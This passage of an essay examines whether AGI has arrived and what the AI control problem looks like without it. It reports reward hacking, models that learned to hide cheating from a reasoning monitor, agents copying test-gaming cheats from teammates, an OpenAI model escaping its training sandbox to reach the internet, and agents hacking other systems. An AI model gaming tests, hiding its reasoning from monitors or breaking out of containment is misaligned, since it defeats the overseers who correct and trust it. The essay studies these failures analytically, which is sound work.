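Researchers could also remove parts of a broad system's knowledge to find out which losses make it easy to stop. They would need separate measures of breadth and dangerous skill, as Burden and Hernández-Orallo recommend, though that pair defined their measures only for the grid and left the relations between the factors to later work. The Hugging Face hack can't show whether control depends on particular powers or on generality, because OpenAI's agents were already broad and people managed to stop them.

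## Whether the AI of 2026 shows that general intelligence is possible

The simplest argument that general intelligence is possible is that human beings have it and are physical systems, so a physical system can have it. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), who think machines still fall well short, use the same example. In *A Definition of AGI*, they call humans "the only existing example of general intelligence" and borrow their tests for machines from human psychology. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, would reject the premise that humans have general intelligence, because they regard people as specialists.

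Even if the argument is sound, its conclusion is about physical systems, and a computer is only one kind. Birds showed that flight was possible, but not whether a steam-powered machine could fly. The argument applies to computers only if a computer can compute, at least closely enough, whatever brains do to produce intelligent behaviour. Penrose denies this. Someone who agrees with him could still expect people to build AGI out of something else, such as neurons grown in a laboratory.

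People would also have to find a design and have the resources to build and run it. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence can run on little power. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain, and its existence doesn't show that engineers can find a faster way. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking is computation and still conclude that reproducing it with machine learning is infeasible.

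AGI is possible if any method can produce it, so the failure of one method wouldn't show that it is impossible. For a 2025 report on the future of AI research, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone could give that answer while expecting a new method to succeed within ten years, or while believing that no method ever will. The survey therefore doesn't show that three quarters of researchers think AGI is impossible.

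### The claim that AGI has already arrived

If existing machines have general intelligence, the argument from the brain isn't needed to show that machines can have it. In a February comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that they do. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, in *Noema*, had earlier made a similar claim, comparing language models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but already general-purpose.

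Chen and his three co-authors, who work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within each. As Erika Johnson explains in an article for their university, they don't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either. They also don't require a machine to work like a brain or to surpass people.

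Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, which Alan Turing's test measures. In a March 2025 experiment, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they recognised the real humans. The middle tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues think language models have passed the first two tiers, and that everyone credits other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

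Chen and colleagues spend most of their comment answering objections. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of the answers, which philosophers criticised in the discussion below it. One objection is that language models have no goals of their own. Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi, if it answered every question accurately, would be intelligent even though it never did anything unprompted. Will Conner objected that forming new goals in an unfamiliar situation might be part of what makes intelligence general. If the reply is right, AGI could exist without meeting Carlsmith's conditions for a dangerous system, because an oracle doesn't carry out plans.

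Another objection is that models lack bodies. Chen and colleagues answer that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's disability did not reduce his intelligence. They say requiring a body shows a bias towards humans. Daniel Story points out that their own definition, which refers to tasks humans can do, has the same bias.

Critics also say that models need far more data than children do. Chen and colleagues respond by comparing two chess masters who now play equally well, though one took ten years to reach that level and the other took one. The comparison works for a skill someone has already learned. It is less convincing for general intelligence, which includes coping with new tasks, because someone who needed ten years to learn each new task would not cope with them.

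The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour. In principle, a huge table that listed a good answer to every possible message could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. But with 50 symbols on the keyboard there are 50<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>170</sup>, possible messages of 100 characters, while the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A real machine therefore has to produce good answers without storing one for every message, and that might be what intelligence is. Maudlin considers the table's size irrelevant, since the example still shows that a system can give good answers without being intelligent. He says that language models are unintelligent systems small enough to exist, but whether they are unintelligent is the question in dispute.

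### The reply in *Nature* and the mathematics that followed

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (a shorter version appeared in *Nature*), Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard for AGI. They say AGI originally meant flexible and dependable competence in unfamiliar situations. Benchmarks measure separate skills under controlled conditions, and developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks or very similar material. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This last point is weak because institutions are slow to adopt even very capable technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor have shown.

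Marcus and his co-authors also make a more philosophical argument, that different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons can learn to sort photographs by whether they contain people, including photographs they haven't seen before, but nobody infers that pigeons reason abstractly. In a study of how people and language models judge news sources, the two often reached the same verdicts, but the models gave confident answers where the evidence was thin and people held back. Overconfidence is itself a kind of behaviour, however, and tests can measure it without anyone looking inside the machine. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which Marcus and his co-authors cite as the original standard, is also entirely about behaviour. Their best objection is therefore that the machines are unreliable, whatever goes on inside them.

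By then, language models had solved some of the open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős collected. Marcus and his co-authors called these results isolated. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they attributed them mostly to the models quickly searching and recombining known techniques. They added that some Erdős problems had stayed open because few people had tried them.

AI's results on hard problems in mathematics and physics can no longer fairly be called isolated. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof, which also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer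 checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions it alongside AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds two open problems in the physics of black holes and a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours.

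Other parts of the objection are stronger. A correct proof may still be a very long recombination of known techniques, although many proofs by human mathematicians are too. Alpöge also guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). And a computer can check mathematical work, which lets a model find and correct its own mistakes, but most jobs have no such checker. The proof is overwhelming evidence of deep ability in mathematics but doesn't show much about ability in other fields.

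### Measurements of breadth

Hendrycks and colleagues count a machine as AGI if its mental skills are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten abilities, following a standard theory of human intelligence, and score each out of 10, so a machine needs all 100 points to count as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
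| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total can mislead, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, because a model could score 90 and still be unable to remember anything from one day to the next. A score of 100 requires mastery of everything tested, so many people with a university degree would fall short. In August 2026 the project's page still gave scores for only these two models, so the 57 is the score of a system several generations old. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, which uses the same framework, identified visual processing and continual learning as the largest remaining gaps.

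Tests of paid work show faster progress. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often evaluators rate an AI agent's work on real freelance projects at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 still fails most of the projects, but its success rate is more than sixteen times the best score at the index's introduction.

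OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Staff chose which tasks to give the agents, so part of the rise could come from a change in their choices.

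Kelly and colleagues looked for weaknesses instead, using questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models got it wrong and at least three out of four people got it right. They then wrote three close variants of each, which made 544 questions in 136 families, and gave every question to each of 18 models six times.

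The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter measure counts a family only if a model gets all four versions right four times each, which means sixteen correct answers in a row. On this measure the five averaged 86%. If a model answers correctly with probability *p* and its errors are independent, then

P(16 correct in a row) = *p*<sup>16</sup>

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, had *p* = 0.978, which would give a score of about 70% if its errors were spread evenly across questions. It scored 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated on a few questions that it consistently gets wrong, with very few mistakes on the rest. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it got wrong only sometimes.

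People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, so the best models did better than a typical person on questions chosen to be easy for people and hard for earlier models. Nobody gave people the sixteen-answer test, so we can't conclude from the 86% figure that models are less reliable than people.

The models' mistakes were very different from people's, though. Across 19 types of question, those that people found harder tended to be easier for models (correlation −0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models struggled to count objects and read text in pictures. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tested models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

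Some of the models' mistakes fit what Marcus and his co-authors say about pattern-matching. In 8% of wrong answers, a model solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. But people made this kind of mistake too. When asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people who answered named a real treaty.

The two kinds of test rank models differently. Claude Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many freelance projects as GPT-6 Astra, but it scored lower on the sixteen-answer measure, 73.7% to 83.4%. A model's score on simple questions is therefore a poor guide to how much difficult work it can do, and vice versa.

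### What is left of "AGI will never be achieved"

Someone who says that AGI will never be achieved might mean that it is impossible, that current methods can't reach it, that it would cost too much, that people will choose not to build it, or that the idea makes no sense.

If Chen and colleagues are right that existing AI systems already meet their definition of AGI, then the claim that AGI is impossible is false by that definition. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that these systems are still narrow in their sense of the word. But then hardly any test result could count against their claim, and it is no longer a useful prediction of what machines will be unable to do. Lucas and Penrose's argument applied only to mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute it, but it does show that any limit of this kind leaves machines able to do mathematics that people had failed to do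 for more than 160 years.

The claim about current methods is still open. Since the 2025 survey, developers have made models larger and also let them reason for longer before answering. Kelly and colleagues found that longer reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the sixteen-answer measure by 42 percentage points for mathematical and symbolic questions but only 3 points for visual ones. Better vision may require something other than longer reasoning. Neither *Humanity's First Exam* nor the Remote Labor Index is designed to measure whether a model can keep learning from experience for months, an ability on which GPT-5 scored zero.

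Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Companies evidently think systems well short of AGI are worth paying for, so they will probably keep funding improvements. Development is therefore less likely to stop for lack of money, though the last gaps between these systems and AGI could be much more expensive to close than the earlier ones.

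Test scores have no bearing on the claim that people will choose not to build AGI. They give some support to the complaint that the idea makes no sense, since the same system can count as AGI by one reasonable definition and fail by another. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to Chen and colleagues, criticizes their question more than their answer, and notes that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". But each definition is clear enough to test, and asking whether AGI has arrived makes sense only once a definition is chosen.

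### Agreeing on the facts and disagreeing about AGI

Even if Chen and Marcus accepted all of these results, they could still disagree about the standard for general intelligence. Chen and colleagues compare a model with an individual person, who is often wrong and knows little about most subjects. Marcus and his co-authors want dependable performance in unfamiliar conditions. More tests on people would help, since they might show that most people don't meet Marcus's standard either.

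People could also disagree about whether behaviour is enough to show general intelligence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces Chen and colleagues' claim to functionalism, the theory that a system has a mind if it functions in the right way, whatever it is made of. No benchmark can settle whether functionalism is true, but the control problem doesn't depend on the answer.

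The more important disagreement is about what future models will be able to do. Two people who both refuse to call today's models AGI might still make very different predictions about whether models will learn continually by 2030, and so disagree about how much control people will need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so scores may become a worse guide just as these forecasts matter most.

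The choice of definition should not affect the estimated probability of losing control, because it doesn't change the machines. In the earlier illustration, P(G) was 0.5, P(loss | G) was 0.2 and P(loss | not G) was 0.02, which gave a total of 11%. Someone who then adopts Chen and colleagues' definition has to set P(G) to 1, because AGI in that sense already exists. If they keep P(loss | G) at 0.2, the total rises to 20%, but that 0.2 was for a more demanding kind of AGI. Under the new definition, P(loss | G) has to be 0.11, which keeps the total at 11%.

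## What limited systems have shown about losing control

No one has tested specialized AI systems against human defenders, which would show how much generality a system needs to escape control. But there are many smaller failures to learn from, and they fall into four kinds that require different capabilities of the system.

| Kind of failure | What happens | Breadth the system needs |
|---|---|---|
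| Misspecified objective | The system scores well on a measure that differs from what its designers wanted | None beyond its task |
| Harmful interaction | Several systems, each working as designed, together produce a result nobody chose | None beyond their tasks |
| Deliberate misuse | Somebody uses a working system to do harm | None, if the user supplies the rest |
| Working against correction | The system's behaviour makes it harder for people to notice a fault, stop the system or change it | Enough to affect whatever people use to correct it |

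How much breadth is "enough" in the last row depends on where the means of correction are. If a simple program learns by trial and error in a toy world that contains its own off switch, it may learn to block the switch because attempts in which it did so earned more points. It can do this without knowing what a switch is. A system in the real world, such as Magpie, the imaginary bank system, would face many more countermeasures and would need far more breadth to get around them all.

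### The boat that didn't finish its race

The standard example of a misspecified objective comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. The program instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

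Designers often give points along the way because an agent learns slowly if its only reward comes at the finish. As DeepMind (2020) explains, these extra points can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". Leaving aside the discount that designers usually apply to later rewards, this means giving every position *s* a value Φ(*s*) and paying Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) for a move from *s* to *s*′. A lap through positions *a*, *b* and *c* then earns

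[Φ(*b*) − Φ(*a*)] + [Φ(*c*) − Φ(*b*)] + [Φ(*a*) − Φ(*c*)] = 0

so going round in circles is worth nothing. CoastRunners paid for every target and never took points back. This particular fault therefore has a mathematical cure, but the cure only stops the extra points from distorting the main objective. Somebody still has to state the main objective correctly, which is easy for a boat race and hard for most other things.

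The researchers could see what was wrong and could have switched the program off at any time. The case is still useful because more skill would only have made the program circle the lagoon more efficiently.

Recent systems have the same fault, and the possible harm is greater. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) mentions an internal OpenAI model that published a researcher's access token in a public code repository while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. This kind of cheating, in which a model exploits flaws in the grading to get a passing score, is called reward hacking.

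A misspecified objective can also produce behaviour that works against correction. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor to read models' written reasoning. At first the monitor could detect cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models under strong optimisation kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it. The researchers wanted honest work, but the reward also reinforced dishonest work that looked honest. This can happen without a model planning to resist its developers or knowing much about the world outside its task.

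### Half a second in 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies' shares, fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered quickly to close 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Staff of two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on the crash on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

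The report traced the crash to one large sale. A trader used an algorithm to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the algorithm was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume each minute, regardless of price or time. Under this rule, high volume serves as a sign of many willing buyers. But the regulators found that high-frequency traders, whose programs hold a contract only briefly, were passing the same contracts back and forth. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

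A simplified model shows how two harmless rules can combine badly. Let *v<sub>t</sub>* be the volume in minute *t*, *b* the volume that has nothing to do with the algorithm, and *m* the number of times each contract it sells changes hands within the minute. Then

*v*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *b* + 0.09 · *m* · *v<sub>t</sub>*

Volume settles at about 1.1*b* if each contract changes hands once, and at 10*b* if each changes hands ten times. At twelve times, 0.09*m* is greater than 1, and volume keeps growing until the algorithm has nothing left to sell or something else stops it.

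At the worst moment, the price of the E-mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second, and the last 6 of those points took five thousandths of a second, according to the exchange's account, filed with the SEC. The fall triggered an automatic five-second pause in trading. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter new orders and led to the recovery. CME has an interest in crediting its own equipment, but prices did turn at about that point. The algorithm wasn't the only cause of the fall. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, says there was "no one culprit", because bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day and buyers were already scarce.

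Wiener's argument about speed fits this case almost exactly. No person can understand a falling market in half a second, let alone stop it. The exchange kept control because it already had an automatic safeguard in place, one as narrow as the programs it stopped.

### Prices that nobody agreed on

Interaction between narrow systems can also do harm slowly, and then a brake is less use. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which each firm left its prices to a simple learning algorithm. The algorithm saw the prices from the previous round, chose a new one, and learned from the resulting profit. It could not communicate with its competitor, and nobody told it to cooperate. The researchers measured the outcome by

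Δ = (π − π<sub>*N*</sub>) / (π<sub>*M*</sub> − π<sub>*N*</sub>)

where π is the average profit the algorithms earned, π<sub>*N*</sub> the profit under ordinary competition and π<sub>*M*</sub> the profit if the firms acted as a single monopoly. Δ is therefore 0 for full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. With two firms, it usually came out between 0.7 and 0.9. If competition would earn each firm $10 million and monopoly $20 million, that means $17 million to $19 million.

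The algorithms had also learned how to keep prices high. When the researchers forced one to undercut the other, its rival cut its own price in response, which made the undercutting unprofitable. Over the next few rounds, both returned to charging more. Cartels punish cheats in much the same way, but these programs had no information about cartels, customers or the law.

The main objection was that the algorithms needed so many rounds to learn this that a real market would have changed by then. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the effect at German petrol stations. They inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in how the stations set prices. Adopters' profit margins rose only if they had competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. We would expect this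 pattern if the algorithms had stopped competing, but the researchers could not inspect the software to check. Learning time may also matter less now. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached high prices, and that small changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high those prices were.

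Whether anyone has lost control of a petrol company's pricing software depends on whose control is meant. The company has full control in the sense that it can switch the software off whenever it likes, but it has little reason to, because the software is making it money. Drivers and regulators do have a reason to stop it, but they may not know that anything is wrong, and there are no secret meetings for an investigator to uncover.

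### A drug-discovery model put to another use

Misuse is the one kind of failure in which the system does exactly what its user wants. Swoboda and colleagues cite Urbina and colleagues (2022), who showed that someone could easily repurpose an AI system for designing medicines. The system generated thousands of potential chemical weapons, some of them possibly deadlier than known ones. The results were computer predictions, and the researchers did not make any of the substances.

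The model could only propose molecules. People supplied the purpose, and anyone who wanted to cause harm would also have needed a laboratory and the skill to use it. Breadth matters here because it changes who can misuse a system. Swoboda and colleagues worry that language models make expert knowledge available to many more people. A specialist tool is dangerous mainly when specialists use it, while a general-purpose model might make up for some of what an amateur doesn't know.

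Making a system more obedient does not help prevent misuse. Russell's machine that learns what people want would need a way to determine whose preferences to follow, and a drug-discovery program has no way to distinguish a chemist looking for medicines from someone looking for poisons.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

Vaid's main experiments are about language models, which are much broader than a trading algorithm but which not everyone counts as AGI. The experiments combine a misspecified objective with harmful interaction. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session in each round as one agent. Every agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and required the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated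 if it made the test pass anyway, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's earlier submissions, each marked "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

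In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated, even though the record was still empty and gave them no example of cheating to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. The sentence accurately described how the check worked, and nobody meant it as permission to cheat. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when given that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it.

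Cheating may spread because agents treat acceptance as permission, or because they learn a working trick from the record. The evidence supports both explanations. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line about an audit reversing the acceptance, which suggests that permission matters, but most agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway. So catching a cheat isn't enough to stop it from spreading if other agents can still read how it worked.

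Vaid also planted one cheat in each of several networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled submissions of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. In one experiment, agents saw an unlabelled record of six teammates' work that included one cheat. Of 80 such agents, 61 cheated when nobody had posted a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the check had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning.

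These figures come mostly from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and other models behaved differently. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1 but only from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This suggests that putting capable agents together doesn't inevitably cause the problem. It doesn't prove that Anthropic has solved it, since another 2026 study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one.

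The tasks were also unusually tempting, because honest agents could never pass. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. The cheating didn't always persist. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, it cheated 39% of the time. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

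Testing one agent at a time would have missed most of this. When tested alone, gpt-5.6-luna followed the rule 93% of the time, but in a team it nearly always broke the rule.

### Two and a half hours in September

In late September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because an internal research model had gained limited internet access on 20 September from a training environment meant to keep it offline. This was OpenAI's second pause in three months, and the company said it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

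According to TechSpot, the model was trying to answer a research question when it found a gap in its restrictions and used it to contact an outside chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should then have ended the run, but it failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

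Several people could have prevented this or cut it short. The engineers who built the environment could have closed the gap, and whoever maintained the automatic shutdown could have found out in a drill that it didn't work. Staff could also have stopped the run by hand much earlier, since someone knew about the alert almost at once. In August, Fortune (2026) had reported new OpenAI procedures under which staff must immediately pause a run if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. The September run went on for about 153 minutes after the alert, two hours past that limit.

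The model doesn't seem to have resisted being stopped. It got around a restriction to reach something useful for its task, which is a failure of control, but TechSpot reports no attempt to disable the shutdown or hide from the people who came to stop it. The first attempt to stop it failed for ordinary reasons, and the second worked. OpenAI also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training that model, which is about as complete a correction as possible.

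According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company's frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is much faster than two and a half hours, but a person or system still has to give the order. In 2010, a fall in the price triggered the trading pause without an order.

Other incidents in 2026 combined human and machine failures in different ways. Nobody had told OpenAI's agents to target Hugging Face before they hacked it in July, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, but OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to test their hacking skills. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests. They didn't have to break out, because Anthropic had given them internet access by mistake, according to Axios' *OpenAI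 blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic then paused some of its training for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

These cases differ more than a single word such as "escape" suggests. Stricter control over what the model was connected to would have prevented Anthropic's incident. OpenAI's July and September incidents also required models that could find a way past a barrier, and this ability will probably improve. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) adds that a model that works on a problem for longer has more chances to do something unwanted. During limited internal use, one such model failed in ways that testing before its release to staff had not caught, and OpenAI suspended access to it.

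### From temporary failures to permanent ones

The narrow cases are good evidence that systems without general intelligence can cause trouble. A boat-racing program, a selling rule and a pair of pricing algorithms produced results their designers did not intend, and the flash crash happened too fast for anyone to stop it. These systems were easy to correct once somebody with a reason to do so noticed the problem, in large part because none of them had any means of affecting the people in charge.

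It would be a mistake to conclude that people will always recover. Suppose that every serious incident has the same independent chance *p* of becoming permanent. The probability of recovering from *n* incidents in a row is then

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* were 14%, people would still recover from twenty incidents in a row about 5% of the time, so twenty recoveries can't confidently rule out a risk that high. It would take about 300 to rule out 1% with the same confidence. Even 300 would be reassuring only about similar systems. A long history of stopping trading algorithms is almost no evidence that people could stop a machine that can predict how they will try to stop it.

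The incidents are equally poor evidence that a permanent loss is coming. Before a model that contacts a chatbot could become one that nobody can ever stop, it would have to obtain computing power, keep copies of itself running and survive everything people tried against it. None of the models in these cases did all three, and the September model may not have been able to do any of them. Many small failures don't add up to a model doing all three. If today's language models are already AGI, as Chen and colleagues argue, the OpenAI incidents aren't evidence about a world without AGI.

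Cases in which a system resists correction would be more informative. The nearest example here is the models that learned to hide their cheating from a monitor, but the researchers had created the incentive themselves and could see the result. Stronger evidence would be a system with obvious gaps in its abilities that kept evading people's attempts to stop it, even after they had noticed the problem and changed their methods.

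## What would remain of the control problem if AGI were never achieved

What remains of the control problem depends on why AGI never arrives. AGI might be impossible, too expensive, or too hard to discover. People might choose not to build it, or they might never agree on what counts as AGI, so that nobody could tell whether it had arrived.

### Four ways AGI might never come

Limited systems already have misspecified objectives, escape their overseers and help people do harm, so those problems remain in every case. Whether the rest of the control problem remains depends on the case.

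| Why AGI never comes | What lapses | What persists | What changes form |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is impossible | Controlling one machine that matches or exceeds people at nearly everything | Misspecified objectives, oversight, misuse | Runaway self-improvement, which might still happen up to some limit |
| Nobody finds it or can afford it | Nothing for certain, since the obstacle might disappear | The same, plus control of systems just short of AGI | Forecasting, which has to give warning of a cheaper method |
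| People choose not to build it | Nothing, as long as somebody still could | The same, plus control of AGI in case the choice fails | Control of machines, which now includes control of their developers |
| Nobody agrees what it is | Only disputes about the word | Everything, however capable the machines become | Rules that mention AGI, which need a measurable trigger instead |

A proof that AGI is impossible would remove the most from the control problem, but whether it also ruled out rapid self-improvement would depend on why AGI is impossible. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires only that machines be skilled at designing machines. If AGI were impossible because no machine can cope with everyday social life, AI might still take over AI research and improve very quickly without ever becoming AGI.

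AGI would stay unaffordable only if the efficiency gains that lower its cost stopped, and nobody could be sure that they had stopped for good. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, cites a study of image recognition in which the computation required for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If AGI cost a thousand times what anyone could pay, and its cost fell at the same rate, somebody could afford it within eight years.

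If people never agree on what "AGI" means, some rules that rely on the term will stop working, though the AI systems themselves will be unaffected. Aguirre mentions leaked documents in which a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion in revenue. A harmless but very popular product could meet that definition, while a dangerous system that nobody had sold would not. A law requiring companies to stop before AGI would have the same problem, and each company could choose the definition that let it continue.

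The probability of losing control without AGI, P(loss | not G), is therefore an average over different worlds. For reasons *i* that exclude one another,

P(loss | not G) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> P(*i* | not G) · P(loss | *i*)

The earlier illustration put the risk of losing control without AGI at 2%. That figure could combine, for example, an 80% chance that natural limits prevent AGI, with a 1% risk of losing control, and a 20% chance that people prevent it, with a 6% risk (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.02). Anyone who expects AGI never to arrive should say which of these cases they expect, because the risk could be several times higher in one than in the other.

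### If people choose not to build it

Aguirre, a physicist, wants people to choose not to build AGI. He thinks a general-purpose system at the level of a human expert might be manageable, since the world already more or less manages many clever people with their own plans. But he expects that competition, and the system's own ability to design better AI, would soon lead to a superintelligence, which he thinks a person could no more control than a fern could run General Motors.

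He reads the letters A-G-I as autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold is better than experts at one task but takes no actions. GPT-4 was general, but it was neither autonomous nor as good as experts. Aguirre locates the greatest danger in systems that are strong in all three, and his proposed rules get stricter as a system combines more of them:

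- A developer could train a system that is strong in one property without permission, though deploying it might require a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptably low.
- A system strong in two would have to be registered, and would need an approved safety case and independent audits before deployment.
- A system strong in all three would need official approval before training, then a safety case guaranteeing that the risk is limited and that nobody can remove its off switch.
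- No one could build any system above certain limits on computation until countries agreed to raise them.

The essay calls for closing the gates to AGI, but its detailed rules would allow AGI below the limits on computation if developers could show that they could control it. Nobody can show this at present, so in practice the rules would ban AGI.

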